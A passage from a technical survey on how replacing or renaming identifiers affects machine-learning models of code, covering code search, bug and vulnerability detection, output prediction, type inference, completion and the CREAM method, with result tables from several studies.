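| OASIS | 86.54 → 83.66 | 88.30 → 68.91 | 63.53 → 36.08 |

For functions that use only the standard library, the three strongest models lost less than three points. The losses were much larger where the programmer had defined new types or helper functions, whose names describe their purpose. Including the helpers' code offset some of the loss. When Voyage-code-3 had to find the main function, its score fell by 27 points with the helpers attached and by 49 without them.

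Random names usually lowered the scores more than placeholders did. For Nomic-embed-code, the score for functions with custom types was 67.65 with placeholders and 48.23 with random names. Wang and colleagues suggest that prefixes such as `func` and `var` still help a model by showing whether a name refers to a function or a variable. The choice of placeholder may therefore matter more for a ready-made embedding model than for one trained on placeholders.

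They also fine-tuned CodeT5+ on 5,472 further pairs, with either original names or placeholders:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Standard library only | Custom types | Helper functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | Original names | 76.51 | 67.00 | 41.91 |
| Original names | Placeholders | 70.19 | 31.93 | 14.97 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 72.69 | 38.66 | 20.44 |

Training on placeholders recovered only about a fifth of the loss for functions with custom types or helpers, compared with about half for code2vec's function naming. Most of the loss in these groups therefore seems to come from missing information that this amount of training couldn't replace. OASIS did worse after the same training, and its score on placeholders in the custom-types group fell from 68.91 to 53.25.

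With CodeT5+ fine-tuned in this way, using placeholders causes a relative loss in MRR of 5% for functions that use only the standard library, 42% for those with custom types and 51% for those with helpers. Even if an attack reduced the score of every targeted query to zero, placeholders would raise a group's average MRR only if attackers targeted a larger percentage of its queries than the percentage of MRR lost by using placeholders.

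## Bug and vulnerability detection without names

In code search, the query describes what the code should do. A bug detector usually has only the code, so it has to infer both what the program does and what the programmer intended. The code's structure is often enough. For example, a program that opens a file and then tries to read from the file's name is wrong whatever its variables are called. But sometimes only a name shows what the programmer intended.

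*Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (Das, Aman and colleagues, 2026) describes a function `resize_image` that expects a width and then a height. A programmer calls `resize_image(img_height, img_width)`. Both arguments are numbers, so the program runs without an error but gives the image the wrong shape.

### Bugs that only names reveal

Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, found a bug of this kind in Angular.js, a framework for web applications:

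```javascript
browserSingleton.startPoller(100,
  function(delay, fn) { setTimeout(delay, fn); });
```

JavaScript's `setTimeout` expects a function to run and then the number of milliseconds to wait. This call passes them in the opposite order. A reader can spot the mistake because `fn` is a common abbreviation for "function". Canonicalization turns the inner function into:

`function(var1, var2) { setTimeout(var1, var2); }`

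`function(fn, delay) { setTimeout(fn, delay); }` looks correct, but it produces the same text as the previous function because the two are alpha-equivalent. An invariant detector must therefore classify both the same way. The functions do the same thing with the values they receive, and which one is right depends on the order in which `startPoller` passes them. If a detector can't see the code of `startPoller`, only the names show the intended order.

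A renaming attack could also hide the bug. If an attacker swaps the names `delay` and `fn` throughout the inner function, the program behaves the same, but the call now looks correct.

Some evidence survives anonymization. In `resize_image(image.height, image.width)`, "height" and "width" are attribute names, which a canonicalizer normally keeps. Python programmers can also name the parameters in the call, as in `resize_image(width=w, height=h)`, and then the order doesn't matter. In the projects that Das and colleagues studied, 9.1% of calls passed all their arguments this way.

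Whether a detector needs names also depends on how much code it reads. In the signal-processing library DSP.js, Pradel and Sen found a loop that tests `2%i==0`, which is true only when the loop counter `i` is 1 or 2. The programmer meant to test whether `i` was even, which requires `i%2==0`. Pradel and Sen's detector reads little more than the operator and the names on either side of it, so it relies on `i` being a typical name for a loop counter. After anonymization, the start of the loop would still show that `var1` counts up from 0, and a model that read the whole loop could use that to find the bug.

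Conventional bug finders such as FindBugs and Google's Error Prone apply rules written by experts and mostly ignore identifiers, so consistent renaming rarely affects their results. Pradel and Sen built DeepBugs to find bugs that these tools miss.

### What DeepBugs learns from names

DeepBugs first learns a vector for each of the 10,000 most common names and literal values in a collection of JavaScript code. It computes these vectors from the words around each name or value, so names with similar uses, such as `length` and `count`, get similar vectors even though they are spelled differently.

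To get examples of correct and incorrect code, Pradel and Sen took function calls from 100,000 files, assumed that nearly all were correct, and made incorrect versions by swapping the first two arguments. For each call, a small neural network receives the vectors for the function's name, the arguments and, where available, the parameters, and estimates the probability that the call is wrong. Two more detectors look for wrong operators, such as `<=` instead of `<`, and wrong operands.

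The table shows each detector's accuracy on artificial bugs in another 50,000 files. The last column gives the number of real problems among each detector's 50 most confident warnings on unchanged code.

| Detector | Accuracy, learned vectors | Accuracy, random vectors | Genuine problems in 50 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | 94.70% | 93.88% | 23 |
| Wrong operator | 92.21% | 89.15% | 44 |
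| Wrong operand | 89.06% | 84.79% | 35 |

Random vectors lowered accuracy only slightly, but DeepBugs could still use names. Each name kept the same random vector in every file, so the network could still learn that `fn` usually comes first in a call to `setTimeout`, even though the vectors no longer showed that `length` resembles `count`. Placeholders would remove these usage patterns too, because `var1` stands for something different in every program and shows only which variable appeared first.

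Poor names cause false alarms. DeepBugs flagged the correct line `var cw = cs[i].width + each;` because `each` is an unusual name for a number added to a width.

Artificial bugs also make the task look easier than it is. *Out of Sight, Out of Place*, a 2020 study of swapped arguments, points out that programmers sometimes swap arguments on purpose, and that DeepBugs is unlikely to learn to tell these swaps from mistakes using artificially swapped examples. Das and colleagues rebuilt DeepBugs for Python and collected 55 real argument swaps that programmers had later corrected. DeepBugs classified 81.8% of the artificial examples correctly, but only 53.6% of the real bugs and their corrections, which is barely better than guessing.

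Their own detector, BugProbe, also reads the code around the call and earlier lines that use the same arguments. It reached 91.1% on artificial examples and 80.9% on real ones, though the second figure is uncertain because it is based on only 55 bugs. BugProbe still depends on names, and the bugs it missed typically involved generic names such as `a`, `b`, `val` and `data`. Anonymization makes every name at least as uninformative as these.

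### The same transformer with and without names

DeepBugs was designed around names, so it provides little evidence of how much performance a model that reads whole functions would lose without them. Chirkova and Troshin measured this in their 2021 study by training the same transformers on ordinary and anonymized code for three tasks: finding misused variables, naming functions and completing code.

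The data came from two public collections, each with 150,000 files from GitHub, one in Python and one in JavaScript. After duplicate files and functions were removed, all the code from any one GitHub user went into the same set, because files from one project tend to share names. About 60% of the data was used for training and a third for testing.

For the anonymized version, the researchers drew placeholders at random from a pool of 1,000. They created the variable-misuse bugs artificially by picking a random place where a function uses a variable and replacing that variable with another from the same function.

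The table gives the results for their best general-purpose architecture, whose attention mechanism accounts for the distance between code elements. Each score is an average over three training runs. The scores differ slightly from those quoted earlier, which come from a separate experiment in the same study.

| Task | Language | Original names | Placeholders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse, accuracy | Python | 81.42% | 81.83% | +0.41 |
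| Variable misuse, accuracy | JavaScript | 76.52% | 78.53% | +2.01 |
| Function naming, F1 | Python | 35.49 | 24.79 | −10.70 |
| Function naming, F1 | JavaScript | 24.67 | 13.70 | −10.97 |
| Completion of values, MRR | Python | 54.53 | 58.78 | +4.25 |
| Completion of values, MRR | JavaScript | 64.11 | 60.83 | −3.28 |
| Completion of node types, MRR | Python | 89.22 | 88.44 | −0.78 |
| Completion of node types, MRR | JavaScript | 90.14 | 88.25 | −1.89 |

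Accuracy on variable misuse again covers only buggy functions, in which the model must find both the error and the right variable. In code completion, the model predicts the type of the next node in the syntax tree, such as an assignment, and its value, such as a variable's name or a number. MRR is again multiplied by 100.

Function-naming scores fell by 30% in Python and 44% in JavaScript when placeholders replaced names. For example, one test function counts how often each word occurs and returns the counts in a dictionary. Its programmer named it "get dictionary". The model with names predicted "get dict", and the model with placeholders predicted "get all".

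More surprisingly, placeholders improved the results for JavaScript variable misuse and for values in Python. Chirkova and Troshin attribute this to the limited vocabulary of the model with names. That vocabulary held 50,000 values for variable misuse and 100,000 for code completion, and about a quarter of the values in the code had to be replaced with unknown-word tokens. In one test file, the model with names could not predict the misspelled variable `argmnents` because it was not in the vocabulary. The model with placeholders treated it like any other variable and predicted its placeholder correctly.

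Unknown words can also hide misused variables, because all the variables with rare names share one token.

The gains therefore show that a placeholder is better than an unknown-word token, not that names are harmful. Current language models split rare names into shorter pieces, so they can process and generate a word like `argmnents`. Chirkova and Troshin chose not to split names, partly because longer inputs would have slowed training considerably. A model that could process every name might well have matched or beaten the one with placeholders.

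The result for variable misuse also depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Python, names | Python, placeholders | JavaScript, names | JavaScript, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with relative distances | 81.42% | 81.83% | 76.52% | 78.53% |
| Learned vector for each position | 74.38% | 77.21% | 55.12% | 66.19% |
| Attention based on distances in the tree | 71.33% | 67.35% | 65.17% | 65.47% |
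| Attention alternating with graph layers | 80.23% | 77.22% | 72.58% | 69.64% |

Replacing names with placeholders raised scores by 11 points in one case and lowered them by about 3 or 4 points in others. The comparison may slightly understate how well models do with placeholders, because the researchers tuned each architecture on code with names and reused those settings for anonymized code.

Names can partly make up for missing structure, so an anonymized model depends more on an accurate syntax tree. When Chirkova and Troshin gave the main model the elements of each Python function without their order or position in the tree, its accuracy on variable misuse fell to 26.81% with names and 12.41% with placeholders. When they hid the node types instead, accuracy was 71.55% with names and 58.55% with placeholders.

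The two kinds of model also make different mistakes. Averaging the predictions of a model with names and a model with placeholders raised accuracy on variable misuse to 86.72% in Python and 82.29% in JavaScript, compared with 82.80% and 79.65% for the best pair of models of the same kind. This combination is not invariant to renaming, since an attacker can still change the prediction of the model that reads names.

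All of these bugs were artificial. A randomly chosen variable will often have the wrong type or come from an unrelated part of the function, and a model can detect that from the code's structure. Programmers are probably more likely to confuse closely related variables, such as a width and a height, which play nearly identical roles in the structure. Names may therefore matter more for detecting real variable misuse than these results suggest.

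### Symbolic names in vulnerability detectors

Many vulnerabilities are visible in a program's structure. A C program that copies text into a block of memory without checking that it fits is just as dangerous whatever its variables are called. By 2018, researchers building vulnerability detectors were replacing names with symbols, though to prepare the data rather than to defend against attacks.

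*VulDeePecker* (2018) describes one of these detectors. It works in five steps:

1. Find calls to library functions, such as `strcpy(buf, str)`, which copies the text in `str` to `buf` without checking its length.
2. Follow the data to collect the statements that affect the call's arguments, or that use its result if the call reads outside input. These statements can come from several functions. In one example, they are eight lines from two functions.
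3. Join the statements into a short piece of code called a code gadget.
4. Delete comments, and replace variables with VAR1, VAR2 and so on, and the programmer's own functions with FUN1, FUN2 and so on. Library functions keep their names.
5. Turn the remaining symbols into vectors, which a recurrent neural network classifies as vulnerable or not.

The numbering applies only within one gadget, so VAR1 can stand for a file name in one gadget and a counter in another. Keeping the library names is essential because a name such as `strcpy` is often the most important clue to a vulnerability.

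*SySeVR* (2018) uses the same idea with the symbols V1 and F1. It starts from arrays, pointers and arithmetic as well as library calls, and so covers 126 types of vulnerability. It extracted 420,627 pieces of code, 56,395 of them vulnerable, from 15,592 programs.

If the numbering follows a fixed rule and the collection of statements does not depend on names, both detectors are invariant to renaming by construction. They can still lose relevant information because, as *SySeVR* notes, different pieces of code can end up with the same symbolic text. Identical pieces can also come from different programs, so assigning whole programs to the training or test set doesn't prevent copies from appearing in both.

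Neither project set out to measure how the symbols affect detection. The two papers' seven research questions concern the types of vulnerability, the neural networks, the choice of statements, the role of human expertise and comparisons with other detectors. The accuracy of the two projects' detectors therefore shows that vulnerabilities can be detected without names, but not whether keeping the names would have improved accuracy.

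Gonçalves cites earlier findings that removing names helps detectors by taking away distracting patterns. His comparison of his starting model, trained on code with placeholders, with an earlier model called NatGen provides no evidence that removing names improved detection, because their F1 scores of 66% and 47% are not comparable. NatGen's score covers only the vulnerable functions, and its accuracy of 92%, precision of 52% and recall of 43% imply that about 8% of its test functions were vulnerable. Gonçalves used equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions and averaged the F1 scores for the two groups. With the same error rates, NatGen would score about 67% on such a test.

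His other results don't show how much removing names hurts detection either, because even the clean score of 66% comes from code with placeholders. Compton and colleagues' experiment with code2vec comes closest to a direct comparison, and there hiding names slightly improved the detection of files with bugs. But it covered bugs in general, and scores were low both with and without names.

### Names that identify the project

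A model can use names to recognise the project a function comes from. If some projects in the data have more known vulnerabilities than others, or if similar functions from one project appear in both the training and test sets, recognising the project raises the test score without helping the model find vulnerabilities in new software.

*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It tests small detectors that use measurements of the code, the words in it, or both. Identifiers are renamed only at test time. The main score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the detector ranks every vulnerable function above every harmless one.

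Names helped the detectors on projects they had trained on but slightly hindered them on a new one. When training and test functions came from a random split of the data, the detectors scored about 0.64, and renaming lowered every score. When they trained on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and were tested on QEMU, a computer emulator, they scored only 0.43 to 0.44, and renaming raised every score slightly.

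A random split can thus exaggerate how much performance a detector loses on ordinary code when names are removed. Names may still be useful for checking new versions of a familiar project, but removing them may cause little or no loss on unfamiliar software. The evidence comes from a single pair of projects, and the gain was slight.

Models that repair vulnerabilities also seem to memorize names. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) renamed some of the local variables in ten cases that existing repair models had fixed correctly, using other natural names such as `size` instead of `len`. The models then failed to produce an equivalent repair in 40% to 70% of the cases. In one case, the correct repair was to check the return value of a decoding function. After the variable `plenbytes` was renamed to `nbytes`, the model inserted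 an irrelevant function call instead.

This test is small, and one researcher judged the repairs by hand. The models also had to start from a perfect score, so any change in their answers could only lower it. But the new names were informative and not misleading. The failures suggest that the model had associated the repair with `plenbytes`, and canonicalization in both training and use would prevent it from learning that association.

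### Detectors based on language models

Large language models can look for vulnerabilities without special training, but renaming can mislead them too. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 22 models on the OWASP benchmark, a collection of programs with known security flaws. Renaming variables, methods and classes misled some of the models, although it left the flaws in place and would not affect most conventional analysers.

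*LLMxCPG* (2025) combines a language model with a graph of the program's syntax, control flow and data flow. The graph helps select the code relevant to a possible vulnerability. One of its robustness tests replaces all function parameter names with random tokens, and the detector's robustness to such changes varied across three datasets. Selecting code by its structure therefore doesn't make a detector invariant to renaming if the language model still reads the original names.

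For a smaller pre-trained model, reducing the influence of names may improve robustness more than it affects performance on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues did this without removing the names, and improved CodeBERT's defect detection results by 8.3% on code with random names in place of the originals and by 0.9% on unchanged code.

To measure how much full anonymization reduces accuracy, researchers would have to train one detector on ordinary code and an otherwise identical one on canonical text, then test both on projects that neither has seen. The tests described here change names only at test time or start from a model that already lacks them. They show that detectors often rely on names, but not how much accuracy a detector would keep if it had never learned to rely on them.

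## Execution prediction, type inference and code completion without names

Predicting a program's output for a given input doesn't require knowing what the programmer intended, whereas a bug detector may need names to infer this. Alpha-equivalent programs all give the same output, so a model that predicts fewer outputs correctly after renaming has failed to use evidence that is still in the code.

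### Predicting a program's output

Le and colleagues, who compared summaries before and after renaming, found that renaming also lowers scores when models predict a program's output. In a first experiment, Pass@1 fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval's classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench's competition programs. Pass@3, which gives a model three attempts, fell from 89.2% to 83.3% on ClassEval and from 97.9% to 80.1% on LiveCodeBench.

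They then compared four kinds of new names, using only programs with many possible paths through the code: 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The table shows Pass@1, averaged over five runs.

| Code | Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from other fields | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
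| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

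The samples are small. Each ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, so the losses placeholders caused there in three models amount to about two programs each. Still, 31 of the 32 scores on renamed code are lower than those on the original code, which is hard to attribute to chance.

### Memorised answers or confused variables

Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help models recall memorised code and its outputs. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for which the correct output differed from the one in the benchmark. A model that still gave the old output was probably recalling it. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output, while Llama 4 Maverick gave it 9 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and 3 times with misleading names.

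Names therefore seem to help some models retrieve old answers, but this can't explain most of the loss in accuracy. Misleading names suppressed Llama 4's old answers more than look-alike strings did, yet they lowered its accuracy on LiveCodeBench by only 4.7 points, compared with 23.8 for the look-alikes. DeepSeek V3 lost 7.5 points there with look-alike strings, although it had never repeated an old output on that benchmark.

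A simpler explanation is that the models mix up the variables. To predict an output, a model has to track each variable's value from line to line, which is harder when the names are nearly identical. Placeholders such as `var1` and `var2` also resemble each other, whereas misleading names are ordinary, distinct words. On LiveCodeBench, the four models lost an average of 14.1 points with look-alike strings, 7.0 with placeholders and 3.2 with misleading names.

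Similarity between names doesn't fully explain the drop. Terms from other fields, such as `adrenaline_fd`, are easy to tell apart but lower performance by 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because they are long and rare in code. On ClassEval, they did the least harm. Training on placeholders might help with both problems, but Le and colleagues tested only ready-made models.

### Conflicting results for newer models

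*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) replaced names with random strings, such as `eAJMfVcq` for `arr`. Eight of the nine models tested scored higher after renaming on both LiveCodeBench and CruxEval. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 97.1% to 98.5% on LiveCodeBench. The exception was Gemini 3, which fell from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 76.8% to 66.2% on CruxEval.

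The results were nearly the opposite in the CruxEval test by Spiess and colleagues described earlier, where GPT-5.2 lost over 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one. The studies also used different prompts. Spiess and colleagues asked for only the answer, while Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked for an explanation and let most models try again after a mistake.

The gains that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report may come from how they scored the models. They made up to two renamed versions of each program and appear to count a program as correct if the model got either version right. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.6% of the original LiveCodeBench programs and 76.6% after renaming. With two independent attempts at the original rate, it would get at least one right on 86% of programs, so the increase doesn't show that renaming helped.

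Their largest losses, of up to 70 points, came from moving the last steps of a loop outside it, not from renaming. These losses may be exaggerated too. All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original LiveCodeBench score, as expected if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures.

GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy in the other study probably has little to do with names. In another test, Spiess and colleagues kept the programs and inputs unchanged and only added instructions about errors and data types to the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, almost exactly as much as after renaming. Its near-perfect score seems to have depended on the precise form of the benchmark's questions. The other 13 models all lost accuracy after renaming, but only 2.8 points on average, and the loss was not statistically significant for eight of them.

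Average accuracy can stay steady or even rise while many correct answers become wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tests two small models that write assertions for hardware designs. Assertions are statements about a circuit's behaviour that a tool can check. Neutral names lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by only 1.0 point and raised that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points, yet 10.2% of Qwen's previously correct answers and 19.5% of DeepSeek's became wrong.

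Adding redundant brackets made even more of the correct answers wrong (21.8% and 27.0%), so these models are unstable in general and not just sensitive to names. A canonicalizer that prints code from its syntax tree could remove both kinds of variation, because the tree usually doesn't store redundant brackets.

### Inferring types

Renaming a variable doesn't change its type either. Shen and colleagues used this fact in a control experiment in their Face/Off study. They selected 317 variables in 217 Python projects, each with a type that follows from the nearby code, as when a program sets a variable to an empty list. They removed type annotations and comments, then changed only the variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that normally goes with a different type. The model had to choose the variable's type from 15 options.

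| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Before rounding, the changes from the original scores ranged from −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini unexpectedly scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders.

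This test was easy because most of the types were simple, such as integers and strings, and all the other names in the code stayed in place. The search experiments showed that removing one kind of name can do little harm even when removing all of them does severe damage.

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 188 tasks from the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict types. The model sees a function's code and the types of all the functions it calls, and has to write the function's own type, which follows from this information by fixed rules. The second version of each task replaces the names of functions, variables, operators and types all at once, so that `not :: Bool -> Bool` would become `f1 :: T1 -> T1`.

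Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.42% to 55.85%, and OpenAI's o3 from 81.91% to 52.66%, even though all the information needed for a correct answer was still there. This does not necessarily contradict the Face/Off result, because He and colleagues replaced far more than a canonicalizer would, including external names such as the operator `+` and the type `Bool`. The original functions are also among the best known in Haskell, so models could have reproduced memorized types instead of inferring them.

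Letting the models reason before answering helped much more when the names were gone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 78.19% to 83.51% on the original tasks and from 30.32% to 51.06% on the anonymized ones. Part of the loss from anonymization therefore came from tasks where the models could infer the type if they reasoned first.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to represent something in the code or represented it but didn't use it. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise a variable's role from the internal states of five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For example, a "gatherer" adds up values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far.

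They measured how often a probe ranked a variable with the role above one without it, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 88%. A classifier given only the name fell from 60.2% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. The models' states therefore carry information about a variable's role that doesn't come from its name, though the other names and the comments were still available. But when an edit to the code removed the role, the probes still reported it in about 70% of cases.

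### Completing code

Code completion is less clear-cut because the beginning of a function doesn't always determine how it should continue. Shen and colleagues took short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, gave models the first line of each solution and part of the body without the English description, and tested whether the completed function worked. The table shows Pass@1 under the four naming conditions of Face/Off.

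| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93% | 61.42% | 65.35% | 55.51% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 62.20% | 52.28% | 58.26% | 40.94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22% | 83.07% | 89.37% | 57.48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19% | 76.38% | 83.85% | 73.22% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even improved slightly with placeholders. Its scores are consistent with a test set of 127 problems, which would make the gain four problems. Chirkova and Troshin's small models had also completed some kinds of code better with placeholders, but mainly because their vocabulary was limited.

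All four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, so a slightly wrong hint seems to be worse than none. One function in the test computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with placeholders. Shen and colleagues then gave it names from a function called `even_odd_count`, so that the body began:

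`even_count = sum(num) / len(num)`

This line still computes the mean, but the model went on to count even and odd numbers and return the difference. In another version, the variable holding the mean was called `mean_absolute_deviation`, and the model simply returned it.

Completion is one of the tasks where anonymization most easily does more good than harm. When the attack uses these misleading names, the break-even share of attacked inputs is zero for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 14% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 19% for LLaMA3 and 29% for GPT-4o-mini. The break-even share for GPT-4o-mini was much higher in summarization, at about 83%.

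### When a familiar name has a new meaning

Anonymization does not help when the tool has to keep the misleading name. Miceli-Barone and colleagues built a test from the swap described earlier, `len, print = print, len`. After this line, a program has to call `len(print(x))` to print the length of x.

"The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" tested models on 1,000 Python functions from GitHub, each preceded by a statement that swaps two built-in functions. It compared the probabilities that a model gave to two versions of the function body: the original, which the swap made wrong, and a corrected one with the two names exchanged. Every model scored zero because it always preferred the wrong version. In two model families, OPT and GPT-3, larger models preferred it more strongly.

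Chat models saw both versions and had to pick one. Anthropic's early Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did so in fewer than 4%.

Unlike renaming, this test keeps the names and changes what they mean. Canonicalizing the local names turns the correct call into `len(print(var1))`, which looks just as wrong as before, so a model can be fully invariant to local renaming and still fail the test.

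A tool could hide the swapped functions, as with `sum` in the earlier example, by putting `var1, var2 = print, len` at the top and `var1(var2(var3))` in the body. The call would no longer look wrong, but the model would have to look up what `var1` and `var2` do. The tool would also have to recognise that `len` has a different meaning after the assignment than on its right-hand side.

Newer models do much better on a related test. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one variant of the rules, familiar operators swap meanings, so `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replace the operators. The table shows accuracy on short programs written by people, with the rules given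 in one of the study's two notations.

| Model | Usual operators | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 88% | 58% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

The first three models did far worse when a familiar symbol had the wrong meaning than when the symbol was unknown, much as misleading names hurt code completion more than placeholders do. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the new rules almost perfectly.

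The column for the usual operators also shows how well models predict execution without meaningful variable names, because Thimmaiah and colleagues had replaced those names with random strings. Three of the models still got 99% or more right, so they didn't need informative names to trace a short program. Length is a bigger obstacle. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual operators, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings.

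## Methods that keep part of the information in names

Placeholders discard helpful names along with harmful ones. Several methods try to keep the helpful part, but by the earlier proof, an invariant model can use only what the canonical text contains. Placeholders that show type and scope preserve invariance, since renaming a variable changes neither. With adversarial training, outlier detection and most of the compromises below, the model still receives names that an attacker can choose, so renaming can still change its output.

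### Hiding only rare names

Chirkova and Troshin (2020) anonymize only the names outside a fixed vocabulary. They keep the names that occur most often in the training data and replace the rest with numbered placeholders. For example, `my_y = np.sin(my_x) + my_x` becomes `VAR1 = np.sin(VAR2) + VAR2`, because `np` and `sin` are common enough to keep.

The table shows accuracy on variable misuse and MRR (times 100) for completing values. The last row gives the best result for models that replace rare names with the unknown-word token instead.

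| Names kept | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JavaScript | Completion, Python | Completion, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.93% | 78.80% | 58.61 | 60.77 |
| 100 | 85.29% | 81.63% | 61.41 | 64.09 |
| 1,000 | 86.76% | 83.05% | 63.90 | 67.24 |
| 10,000 | 87.72% | 82.68% | 65.25 | 69.34 |
| 50,000 (misuse) or 100,000 (completion) | 87.02% | 82.16% | 64.27 | 70.05 |
| Best result with UNK | 81.42% | 76.33% | 55.07 | 63.90 |

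In Python variable misuse, the first 100 names give more than half of the total gain. Adding names beyond the first 10,000 doesn't help in three of the four columns. A rare name occurs only a few times in training, so its vector stays close to its random starting point, whereas each placeholder occurs thousands of times. A model that kept all 622,000 Python names reached only 80.16%, less than the model that kept none.

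For the first row, Chirkova and Troshin replaced every value in the syntax tree, including library names and constants such as `None`, which a canonicalizer would keep. Part of the gain from the first few hundred names therefore probably comes from words that an attacker could not have renamed.

The guarantee that renaming won't change the model's output holds only when one rare name replaces another. Changing `my_x` to `my_z` has no effect, but the model sees the change from `data` to `result` because both names are frequent enough to be kept. An attacker can also give a rare variable a frequent name. If the method keeps 1,000 names, the model could receive about 10¹⁵ versions of a function with five variables. If it keeps 20, there are still about 2.5 million versions. With 20 names, a function with two variables has only 421 versions, few enough for a tool to try them all and check that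 the output stays the same.

Chirkova and Troshin didn't attack their models, but smaller vocabularies had hardly protected code2vec.

### Subtracting the effect of names

Gao and colleagues leave all the names in place and try to reduce their influence on the answer. Their method, CREAM, starts from a causal graph with three routes to the prediction:

- from the code without its names
- from the names alone
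- from the names and the rest of the code, considered together

They regard the second route as the harmful one. It lets the variable name `f` suggest "open" even when the function sorts a list. The third route lets a name help when it fits the surrounding code.

CREAM separates the routes by running the same network on three inputs: the code without its identifiers (which gives the score Z_f), the identifiers alone (Z_t), and the complete code (Z_k). For the first tenth of training, the network learns from each input separately. After that, it also learns to give the right answer from the average of the three scores.

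When the model is in use, CREAM first computes the total effect, (Z_f + Z_k + Z_t)/3. It then estimates the direct effect of the names by asking what the total would be if only the names were available. This is (u + u + Z_t)/3, where u gives every answer the same score and stands in for the two missing inputs. Subtracting α times the second quantity from the first, and dropping constants that don't affect the ranking, leaves

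Z = Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α) Z_t

Suppose the renamed sorting function gets these scores:

| Answer | Z_f | Z_k | Z_t | Z with α = 0 | Z with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| open | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 |

The model predicts "open" without the subtraction and "sort" with it. No value of α makes the model invariant to renaming, because even at α = 1, Z_k is computed from the complete code, including names. Only Z_f is computed without names, and its input doesn't show which uses belong to the same variable. Gao and colleagues set α between 0.4 and 0.8. Higher values kept improving results on renamed code, but scores on ordinary code peaked at around α = 0.6.

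The table gives their results for CodeBERT. In the last two columns, random identifiers from the dataset replace the original ones.

| Task | Original names | Original names, CREAM | Random names | Random names, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming, F1, six languages | 40.81 | 40.49 | 17.91 | 26.08 |
| Vulnerability detection, accuracy | 63.47% | 64.05% | 57.24% | 62.01% |
| Sorting programs by the problem they solve, accuracy | 97.96% | 98.28% | 95.76% | 97.56% |

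CREAM barely reduces performance on ordinary code. In function naming, it breaks even with the model without CREAM when about 4% of inputs are attacked, and in the other two tasks it breaks even when none are.

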